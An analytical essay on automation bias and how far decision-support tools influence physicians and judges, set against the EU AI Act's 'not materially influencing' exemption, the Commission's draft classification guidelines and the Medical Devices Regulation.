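# When advice becomes the decision: automation bias and the "not materially influencing" test in medical diagnosis and the courts

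## What it means for a tool to influence a decision

Decision support is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation but leaves the formal decision to them. Physicians use it to read scans and choose treatments, and judges in many American courts use it when they rule on bail. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States generally set looser requirements for such software than for software that decides alone, so the requirements for a tool can depend on how much it can influence a decision and still count as support.

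A physician examines a man with chest pain and suspects a strained muscle. She types her findings into a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, and its reply lists a clot in the lung as the most likely diagnosis. She orders a scan. A judge deciding bail reads the output of a risk assessment instrument, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The score is high, and he detains the defendant. Both made the decision themselves, but the physician might have ordered the scan anyway, and the judge might have detained the defendant on his criminal record alone.

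That uncertainty has legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the EU's AI Act exempts a tool on its list of sensitive uses from high-risk status if the tool poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under this test, a tool materially influences a decision if it affects the decision's substance and thereby its outcome. An exempt tool avoids the Act's strict duties on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, which start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The provider first assesses its own tool, so a narrow reading of "influence" could exempt many tools that physicians and judges follow.

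### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

Much of the worry about decision support concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information should have led the person to a different answer. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as when a physician prescribes the drug that the software recommends although the chart records an allergy to it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it and the person took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong.

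The idea of automation bias comes from cockpits and control rooms. Airlines and power plants automated to reduce human error, and in the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began to study the new errors that came with automation. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted such failures into misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and treated automation bias largely as a problem of attention, in which people stop checking for themselves.

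*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a project for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that called for a button press. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The gauges on the screen were always right, and the students with the monitor knew it. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the monitor. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

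Over the whole session, though, the students with the monitor did better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that people without an aid outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. In the NASA counts, the monitor lowered accuracy on the events where it failed and raised it on the others, so whether an aid seems to help depends heavily on which events are counted. The participants were students using a joystick with nothing at stake, so their error rates don't transfer to a hospital or a court, but the method of comparing the same events with and without the aid does.

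Anchoring is a different thing. It is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement, even when that number is uninformative, and it needs no machine: a prosecutor's bail request can anchor a judge as well as a risk score can. Researchers often measure the pull of advice by its weight,

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates with and without AI, and found that the tool's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. They interpret this as anchoring, which may be partly right, but they also note that moving about halfway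 towards good independent advice is generally rational. To tell whether an expert was biased or averaging sensibly, one also needs to know how much weight the advice deserved.

Trust in a tool is justified when the tool deserves a lot of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as a behavior, and one can occur without the other. Skitka's students thought the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. If a physician follows a tool with a long record of success on similar patients, nothing in the chart contradicts it, and it turns out to be wrong, she has made an error without showing automation bias.

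### Agreement, switching and over-reliance

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output, is the easiest measure to obtain. A hospital or court can compute it from its records. It reveals very little about influence, because two competent assessors of the same file will often agree independently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this objection to studies that measure reliance by alignment with an AI, because alignment does not show whether the person was right or how the advice affected them.

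The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person decides differently because they saw the output. Laboratory researchers usually measure it by asking for a decision, showing the output and then asking again. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the "switch fraction" is the number of decisions that users changed to agree with the system, divided by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with it. The switch rate is instead divided by all cases, so the two figures can differ widely. If a physician first disagrees with a tool in 10 cases out of 100 and changes her decision to agree with it in 5 of them, her switch fraction is 50% and her switch rate is 5%.

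A weakness of the ask-twice procedure is that committing to an answer may change how a person then uses advice. A judge who finds the score on top of the file has not committed to an answer first. Researchers have also mostly tested novices this way rather than judges or physicians, recruiting novices in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Over-reliance means following a wrong output, so being influenced by a correct one does not count, however strong the influence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the fraction of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the two initially disagreed and the AI was wrong. Initial disagreement is required because if a physician had already settled on the same wrong diagnosis as the tool, her final answer is no evidence that she relied on it. *Biased Minds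 Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that this limit applies whenever the first decision and the advice coincide.

Alberdi (2009), writing about alerting tools in health care, objected to the term "over-reliance", arguing that it suggests a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support and encourages remedies, such as training, that address only some of the causes. It seems best to use the term to describe an outcome without implying a cause.

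In bail cases, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so it is often impossible to tell whether the risk score was wrong. The score also predicts only one of the things a judge may properly weigh. A court may therefore be able to measure how much the score influences decisions without having a good way to measure over-reliance.

### One hundred bail files

A tool's influence is the difference between the decision a person makes with its output and the decision the same person would have made without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, frame the question for courts this way, as a comparison between a human deciding alone and a human deciding with a tool.

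Suppose a judge rules on 100 bail files, each with a score that amounts to "release" or "detain". His rulings match the tool in 70 files when he can see the score, and would have matched it in 68 if the score had been hidden. The net effect of showing the score is two more matching files, so the 70% agreement rate does not show that the tool settles most of his cases.

Two is the minimum number of files in which the tool changed the decision. The judge may have moved towards the tool in some files and away from it in others, perhaps because he found a score absurd and went back to the evidence, and those changes would partly offset each other. The table shows three possibilities.

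| | Matches, score visible | Matches, score hidden | Switches towards tool | Switches away from tool | Switch rate | Net change in matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 68 | 2 | 0 | 2% | +2 |
| Judge B | 70 | 68 | 12 | 10 | 22% | +2 |
| Judge C | 68 | 68 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 |

Judge C's net change is zero, yet 20 of 100 defendants got a different ruling because he saw a score. Judges A and B have identical totals but very different switch rates, and those totals allow a still wider range. With the score hidden, the judge disagrees with the tool in 32 files, so at most 32 can switch towards it. With the score visible, he disagrees in 30, so at most 30 can have switched away. Totals of 70 and 68 are therefore compatible with anywhere from 2 to 62 switched files.

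A score can also change individual decisions without changing the detention rate. If it leads a judge to detain ten people he would have released and to release ten he would have detained, he still detains the same number of people.

In any one file, the judge either sees the score or doesn't, so nobody can observe how the judge would have ruled otherwise. A trial that shows scores in randomly chosen files can estimate the 70 and the 68, because random selection makes the two sets of files similar on average, but it can't by itself distinguish Judge A from Judge B. A small average effect in such a trial is good evidence that the tool did not push rulings far in one direction, but weaker evidence that it left individual rulings unchanged.

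The decision a person would make without the tool also changes over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) separate the immediate effect of first seeing a tool's output from a habituation effect, the further effect of long use. Together, these make up the global effect of having the tool on every case rather than never having it. They also define a "skilling effect", the difference between a person who has just lost the tool and one who never had it. Their formulas compare patient outcomes, but the same comparisons work for rulings.

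Suppose our judge has read scores for two years and now weighs age and past arrests much as the tool does. He matches the score in 70 files when he sees it, and in 68 when it is hidden for a morning. If he had never used the tool, he might have matched it in 55. Hiding the score would therefore show an effect of two files, while the full effect of having the tool is 15. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation.

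A tool can also influence a physician who does not follow its recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult written cases. Those shown a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. When the recommendation was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it on the grid of options, though that shift on its own could be due to chance. A count of agreements would record each of these plans as an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, even if the physician had started from the recommendation and adjusted it.

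### Where an output enters the decision

Tools differ in what they produce and when it reaches the person making the decision. A retrieved document, such as an earlier judgment or a clinical guideline, arrives while the person is still gathering material. It contains no view on the case, but a judge who reads three precedents out of thirty considers the case on a different basis from a judge who reads three others.

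A flag directs attention to something, such as a scan that may need a second look or a file with a missing form. Its failures tend to be omission errors, because people look less carefully at what isn't flagged.

A score estimates one factor in the decision, such as the chance that a defendant will miss court. The judge still has to decide how much risk justifies detention. The tool's designers have often made part of that decision for him, since courts commonly see a category rather than a probability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that setting the cut-off between "low" and "high" is a normative choice, because someone has to decide whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high.

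Rankings and recommendations affect the choice itself. A ranking of possible diagnoses sets the order in which a physician considers them, and may keep a low-ranked one from being considered at all. A recommendation names one option. The sepsis experiment gives little support to the idea that less prescriptive tools have less influence. Physicians who saw two or three "options to consider" chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, against 15.6% for unaided physicians. Others saw only "options to avoid". When that list wrongly included good treatments, the share choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The advice changed which plans physicians chose, but none of the three formats significantly changed the quality of decisions compared with unaided physicians.

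An LLM can draft text after a person has decided, as when it turns a physician's notes into a discharge letter or a judge's conclusion into a written ruling. It can also draft a complete judgment, with facts, reasons and result, before the judge has decided. A judge who starts from such a draft inherits its selection of facts and its wording, and may keep most of both even if he changes the result.

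## The view that a tool's task settles the question

A provider, the company or public body that puts a tool on the market, has to know which rules apply before anyone uses it. Switch rates and over-reliance only show up once people work with the tool, and they can differ between two hospitals that bought the same software. The EU legislature tied a tool's legal class to the task the provider built it to do, which the provider knows from the start.

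The most detailed official account of this approach is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment on 19 May. The Commission explains that a provider must assess a tool's intended use before selling it or putting it into service, because a high-risk tool has to meet the Act's requirements at that moment, whether or not anyone uses it yet. The resulting class also holds in every member state. A test based on measured influence would struggle to achieve that consistency, since staff in one country might rely on a tool that their colleagues elsewhere ignore.

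The Commission also argues from proportionality. It wants to spare most AI tools in sensitive fields unnecessary burdens and keep the strict duties for a limited set of uses. Without an exemption, the same duties could apply to a program that finds duplicate forms in a benefits office and one that recommends refusing a claim. On this view, a description of what the two programs do is enough to distinguish them, without an experiment to test their effect on staff.

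### From the list to the exemption

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a tool can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws named in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to check the product before sale. This includes some medical devices. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone tools whose use is listed in Annex III. The Article 6(3) exemption, which the Commission calls the "filter", applies only to tools that are high-risk under Article 6(2), so a tool that is high-risk under Article 6(1) remains so even if it has little influence on decisions.

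Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, such as evaluating whether a person qualifies for public benefits, so a tool isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. The list of uses is complete unless the Commission amends it.

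A provider can work through the rest in this order:

1. Does the tool's intended purpose include a use in Annex III? If not, Article 6(2) doesn't apply.
2. Does the tool profile people? If so, it is high-risk and the exemption is closed to it.
3. Does the tool's task meet at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? If not, it is high-risk.
4. If it does, the provider documents its assessment and registers the tool. The strict duties then fall away, both for the provider and for the organisation that uses the tool.

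The answer depends on the tool's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. This gives the provider a good deal of control, which the European Commission tries to limit. If a company presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them.

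A buyer can also change a tool's class. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an existing tool a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. This could happen to a benefits agency that sets up a general chatbot to recommend decisions on claims. But if a provider limits a search tool to finding documents and makes this clear in all its materials, an official who asks it for a verdict is using it outside its intended purpose. That misuse doesn't change the tool's class, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

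### The four conditions

Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, defines material influence as an effect on a decision's substance, and thereby its outcome. As the European Commission quotes the recital, this definition applies whether a person or a machine decides.

The definition sets no threshold. A tool that changes one decision in a thousand has affected the substance and outcome of that decision, and the word "materially" does little to clarify how many such changes are too many. The provider doesn't have to work this out if the tool meets one of the four conditions, because each describes a kind of task. The Commission regards the list as exhaustive and reads each condition narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights.

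A tool qualifies for this exemption if its provider intends it for a narrow procedural task. The legislature's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds the example of a tool that sorts school applications by the grade each pupil is applying for. Sorting stops being procedural once it involves a value judgement. If a tool labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or gives them a score or a rank, the Commission expects it to have a broader effect on the assessment and does not exempt it.

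One of the Commission's examples, a tool for visa files, shows how small the difference can be between what is allowed and what is not. The tool may scan each file, convert it to text, sort the pages into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It must not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, suggest next steps or assess credibility.

A tool may also improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing a text that someone has drafted. The Commission stresses that the legislature chose the word "improve" and not "review". The tool may verify or refine the result, but its provider must not intend it to produce a materially different one, and its changes must not alter anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A program that flags errors or contradictions in finished work therefore meets this condition, but one that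 checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different solution does not.

A program that flags a contradiction in an official's reasoning can change the outcome, just as one that proposes a different decision can. An official who learns of the contradiction may well reopen the case and decide it the other way, though she has to find the new answer herself instead of being given it.

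Tools that look for patterns in past decisions have the most latitude. Such a tool may compare a finished human assessment with earlier ones and report any deviations. The legislature's example is a tool that detects inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The Commission accepts that the comparison can inform a human review that changes or replaces the original assessment, with limits. The person must have completed every step of the assessment first. The tool may not extract criteria from the old decisions and use them to propose a new result. The reviewer must consult the material behind the first assessment as well as the tool's finding, so the tool should give details of a discrepancy and not just flag it.

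The condition for preparatory tasks, which take place before the assessment itself, probably matters most for decision support. The legislature's examples are indexing, searching, processing and linking files, and recital 53 requires that the possible impact on the later assessment be "very low". The Commission looks at the task's role in the process and at how close it comes to the final human decision. It accepts that general information supporting an official can be preparatory, but excludes a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" because it considers that a tool intended to produce one plays a decisive role. Its example of an acceptable tool gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, and possibly internal guidelines, without analysing the claim.

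The Commission treats a tool's recommendation as decisive by definition, whether or not anyone follows it. A tool that recommends outcomes in a listed field would be ineligible for the preparatory exemption even if officials followed it only a quarter of the time, roughly as often as physicians did in the sepsis experiment. The Commission presumes the opposite for search tools, which can count as preparatory even if what they select steers the result, as long as they don't evaluate the case at hand.

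### Human reviewers, combined tools and profiling

The European Commission doesn't accept human review of every output as a ground for exemption, though many providers will want to rely on it. Adding a reviewer doesn't change the tool's purpose, and high-risk tools must already have human oversight, so oversight can hardly exempt them. A tool that recommends refusing claims stays high-risk even if an official has to sign each refusal. The reviewer's role can still be evidence of what the tool's task is, for example if it helps to show that the tool only prepares material for an assessment that the reviewer then carries out.

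A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module extracts the facts from a benefit claim, another finds the relevant rules and a third combines the two into a recommended outcome. The first two might be exempt if the provider sold them alone. But the Commission treats systems that form part of a larger one as a single system when their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", and the parts then lose their exemptions. It applies the same principle to AI agents, programs that carry out linked actions, when those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural or preparatory module linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

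An AI tool that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or likely behaviour. Any AI tool is automated, so the provider has to check whether its tool uses personal data and whether the purpose is to evaluate someone. Classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement about them. A customs tool that scores the risk of a shipment from its container number, route and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

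The profiling rule applies even when the person profiled is not the subject of the decision. The Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The tool might otherwise be exempt under the condition for detecting decision patterns, but it can't be because it profiles the recruiters. A tool that profiles people for an Annex III use is high-risk whether or not its output influences any decision.

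### What the provider has to file

The provider must document its self-assessment before the tool goes on the market, but no authority has to approve it in advance. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the tool's intended purpose, explain why the tool falls under Annex III, identify the condition that exempts it and explain why it doesn't profile anyone. None of these items requires the provider to test how people respond to the tool.

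The provider also has to register the tool in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept this duty but shortened the form. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the earlier form, which required providers to summarise their grounds for considering the tool "not-high-risk" and list the member states where they had made it available. The amendment removed both entries, but providers still have to name the condition they rely on. An agency that looks up a tool before buying it, as the Commission encourages, can therefore learn that the provider claims the tool performs a preparatory task, but not the grounds for that claim.

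National market surveillance authorities can demand the full assessment, evaluate the tool themselves and order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules. If they find that the provider misclassified the tool to get around those rules, they can fine the provider. These checks come after the provider has classified the tool, and they depend on an authority having a reason to look.

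### Is material influence a test of its own?

Suppose a provider sells a tool that sorts the papers in benefit claims into fixed folders, which would ordinarily be called a procedural task. An agency runs a trial in which officials see the folders for randomly chosen claims and the unsorted papers for the rest. The officials refuse claims more often when they see the folders, perhaps because the folder on past overpayments opens first. It isn't clear whether the tool is still exempt.

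The tool keeps its exemption if the absence of material influence is only the reason for having the four conditions, because one of them covers its task. If that absence is a separate requirement, the trial is a serious problem for the provider. The text of Article 6(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, tends to support the exemption. The first sentence exempts tools that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing decisions, and the next provides that this "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled".

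The draft guidelines are less clear. In paragraph 88, the European Commission rules out any "separate or independent assessment" of risk beyond the four conditions and accepts that a tool may qualify even if some risks remain. Although this seems to settle the matter in the provider's favour, the Commission adds at the end of the paragraph that the conditions must be interpreted in light of the principle that the tool should not materially influence the outcome.

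In paragraph 85, the Commission writes that a tool which meets a condition "typically" has no material influence. This allows that some tools may meet a condition and still influence decisions, and the Commission doesn't explain there how to treat them. In paragraph 105, it says that tools that meet the conditions should not count as a significant risk, in particular because they lack influence. Lack of influence is therefore the rationale for the list of conditions, not a further requirement.

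Elsewhere the Commission uses material influence as a working test. It applies the test to combined systems, and it approves the tool that gives benefits officers legal references partly because the output doesn't materially influence the decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm likewise says the filter excludes listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, subject to certain conditions. A provider who read only that summary might reasonably think that the main thing to prove was a lack of material influence.

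The condition for detecting decision patterns is a strong argument against treating material influence as a separate test. It allows a tool to influence a completed assessment, or even lead to its replacement, as long as there is proper human review. A separate test of material influence would rule out much of what this condition allows.

The best reading of the draft is probably a middle one. For a tool that works alone, influence helps to interpret the conditions, so a likely effect on decisions counts against a tool whose task is only arguably procedural or preparatory. For a tool that works together with others, the provider has to assess influence. On this reading, the folder tool would keep its exemption unless the order of the folders amounted to a ranking by importance, in which case its task was never purely procedural. The agency's trial would be a good reason to re-examine the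 task, but it wouldn't end the exemption by itself.

Evidence about effects has a clearer role in changing the conditions themselves. Under Article 6(6), the European Commission may add or modify conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some tools on the Annex III list pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if equally concrete and reliable evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. A series of good trials showing that document sorting regularly shifts decisions could therefore lead the Commission to delete the procedural condition for every provider, even if one trial would not end a single provider's exemption.

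### The status of the guidelines and the dates of the law

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and released a draft in May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. There was no sign of them by early December. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed recent developments, including a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk tools must carry out, but not final guidelines on classification.

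The final guidelines could still resolve the ambiguity about material influence, but they would not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, as the European Commission acknowledges. The guidelines will nevertheless carry weight long before a case reaches that court because, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

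The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also delayed the high-risk rules. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

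Many existing tools will have even longer to comply. If an Annex III tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union goes by the date the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged tool after the deadline. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An unchanged tool that a private health insurer uses to price its policies has no such deadline.

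## How the EU test sorts court and medical tools

Sorting tools by task makes sense if the exempt tools influence people less than the high-risk ones. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies dozens of example tools, and many differ from another example in only one feature. Such pairs can be compared to judge whether the exempt tool would sway a reader less than the high-risk one. In some pairs it clearly would, but in several others the two tools seem about equally persuasive. The examples are not exhaustive, and the Commission may update them.

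### Tools for judges

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI meant to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court. The legislature joined research and interpretation to application with "and", but the European Commission reads them as alternatives, so a tool that helps with either is covered, even if it doesn't recommend a result.

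Recital 61 gives the reasons for listing courts, citing the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. Under the recital, AI may support judges but should not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Tools that write judgments are still legal if they meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The recital does not specify how much of a generated draft a judge must rewrite before the decision counts as hers.

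A court tool can fall outside point 8(a), fall inside it but qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, or be high-risk. The Commission's examples include all three for most kinds of court work:

| Work | Outside point 8(a) | Inside but exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling new claims | Assigns cases by judges' specialisation and workload | Labels a claim by type, such as contract or inheritance | Recommends whether a claim is admissible |
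| Finding law | Searches by keyword or area of law | Public case-law database with natural-language search and summaries | Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply |
| Working with the file | Builds a timeline from the evidence; transcribes hearings | Extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases | Selects key arguments from a transcript (possibly) |
| Writing the judgment | Turns a judgment into a press release | Checks a finished draft for unaddressed facts | Drafts the reasoning or the decision |

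The distinction is most convincing for new claims. Labelling a claim "contract" or "inheritance" rarely decides the case, and a clerk can quickly see if the label is wrong. A recommendation to reject a claim as inadmissible can end the case before anyone considers its merits, and the Commission denies the exemption even if court staff review the recommendation later. For admissibility, it exempts only technical checks.

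Case assignment is harder to classify if the test is influence on outcomes, since two judges may decide the same file differently. The Commission nevertheless treats it as administration, because the tool takes no part in anyone's legal reasoning. The Commission would reconsider if the tool also assessed a legal question about the case, such as whether the court has jurisdiction.

Whether a legal research tool is high-risk depends on who describes the case. Suppose a tenant withheld rent because the heating failed. A tool that reads the file, selects three precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk. If the judge instead types "tenant withheld rent after heating failed" into a case-law database, she may get the same three precedents with a summary of each, but the database is exempt. She has had to work out what the case is about, but it isn't clear that she would read the precedents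 more critically or look for others.

The European Commission exempts the database because it performs a narrow procedural task. Ranking usually goes beyond such a task, and the Commission doesn't explain how a natural-language search could return useful results without ranking them. The Commission says elsewhere that a tool which identifies the relevant legal aspects of retrieved sources and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. Probably the best way to reconcile the examples is to read the exemption as covering summaries written for all users, but not summaries tailored to a particular judge's case.

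The timeline tool stays outside point 8(a) because it organises factual material without evaluating it or drawing conclusions. That is easy to accept when the evidence is consistent, but less so when it conflicts. Suppose a witness says a phone call took place at nine o'clock and the phone company's records put it at ten. Listing the call at only one of those times means choosing between the two accounts, so the tool seems to fit the Commission's description only if it shows both and leaves the choice to the judge. Even then, the tool has selected what counts as an event, and a judge who works from the timeline may never notice an omission.

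A speech-to-text tool that transcribes a hearing is outside point 8(a), even if the judge later uses it to find where a topic came up. The Commission accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights, but says this doesn't change the tool's technical purpose. Its view could be different if AI then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. It is hard to see why a selection of events would sway a judge less than a selection of arguments. She may even be warier of the arguments, since she knows they come from the parties, while a list of dates looks like a neutral record.

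Tools that draft judgments are the clearest high-risk case, and a judge who starts from a complete draft has good reason to be wary of its influence. The European Commission also counts tools that draft small-claims decisions or orders for payment from templates as high-risk, even when nobody disputes that the money is owed. It allows no exemption because the draft is so close to the decision. Yet in undisputed cases most judges would probably issue the same order without the tool, so its switch rate could be close to zero. The strict rules may still be worthwhile, for example to catch a tool that gets the amounts wrong, but they would be justified by the harm from errors, not by a large influence on judges' views.

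### Checking a finished judgment

The draft guidelines also describe a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address. The European Commission exempts it as an improvement to completed human work, as long as it does not assess credibility, determine what happened, suggest answers, "or otherwise materially influence the judicial determination of the facts".

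The final condition is circular. The list of exempt tasks is meant to spare providers from measuring influence, but this condition requires them to show that the tool has no material influence to qualify for the exemption. The word "otherwise" means that avoiding the listed activities isn't enough.

Suppose the tool reports that a draft conviction never mentions a neighbour's statement that the defendant was at home. The judge rereads the statement, finds it believable and acquits. Under recital 53's definition, the tool has materially influenced the decision. If the Commission meant its condition literally, the tool would lose its exemption because it caught an omission it is meant to catch.

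A more workable reading is that the tool may reopen a question but may not push the judge towards an answer. That would allow the report about the neighbour. The provider could also test whether the tool pushes judges in one direction, which it can do without suggesting any answers. If it reliably flagged missing evidence against defendants but often missed gaps in the evidence in their favour, judges who responded sensibly to each report would still convict more often. Neither the tool's description nor a single case would reveal this.

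On average, a check like this probably sways judges less than a generated draft does, because the judge has already formed a view and can compare the report with it. The Commission's distinction is sensible, but its wording makes it hard for a provider to know which category a tool falls into.

### Reoffending scores and lawyers' tools

A score that predicts reoffending comes under point 6(d) of Annex III, in the law enforcement list. The European Commission counts criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities, so point 6(d) covers scores used by judges as well as those used by police, prisons and probation officers.

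Article 5 bans AI that assesses a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. Scores for defendants can avoid the ban if they support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The Commission's examples include scores for young suspects detained by the police and for prisoners seeking parole.

A score that avoids the ban is still high-risk and cannot be exempted, because it profiles the defendant. It processes personal data, such as a criminal record, to predict how the defendant is likely to behave. Like any profiling tool, it remains high-risk whether or not judges follow the score.

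Many risk assessment instruments also predict whether a defendant will miss court. Missing court is not necessarily an offence, so a tool that predicts only this may fall outside point 6(d). It could still come under point 8(a) if it helps a judge apply bail rules to the defendant's circumstances. Under either point, the tool would be profiling the defendant, so it couldn't use the exemption.

The exempt counterpart is a tool that collects and pre-sorts earlier convictions, probation reports and other records into a case file, which the Commission considers preparatory. A list of eight convictions may incline a judge to detain as much as a "high risk" score does, perhaps more, since the convictions are facts. The better argument for treating the two tools differently is that a judge can check a conviction against the record and decide how much it matters, whereas a score has that weighting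 built in.

AI tools for the parties' lawyers fall outside point 8(a) because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. A defence lawyer can therefore use an LLM to find precedents, apply them to the facts and write a complete argument for acquittal without making it high-risk under point 8(a). If the court used the same program to produce the same text for the judge, the program would be high-risk. Similarly, the European Commission says that an expert appointed by the court may count as acting on the court's behalf when preparing a report under its instructions, but an expert hired by a party does not.

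This could be justified if judges read a lawyer's brief differently from a memo written by the court's own software. A judge knows that the brief is partisan, and the other side can answer it, while nobody may have the chance to answer the memo. But this protection depends on a capable opponent. If one side has no lawyer, a well-written brief from the other may influence the judge as much as an official draft would. The judge also can't tell from a brief's source whether the precedents it cites are real.

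### Diagnostic software and the Medical Devices Regulation

The material influence test does not apply to much diagnostic AI, because the Article 6(3) exemption is available only to tools on the Annex III list, which does not include diagnosis. Diagnostic software usually becomes high-risk under Article 6(1) instead, because an outside body has to check it before sale. The European Commission says the AI Act does not change a product's risk profile and builds on the risk classes in the sector's own law.

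For medical software, that law is the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). It divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in class IIa or above, so all AI devices in those classes are high-risk under the AI Act, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out.

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and to III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa or IIb. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers generally assess their own products.

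Suppose a company sells a program that suggests diagnoses for patients with chest pain. Rule 11 puts the program in class IIa at least, because its output is information for a diagnostic decision, and probably higher, because a missed clot in the lung can kill. The rule applies no matter how strongly the suggestions sway the physician, and even though she makes the final diagnosis. It therefore covers software that a company describes as "only supporting" diagnosis.

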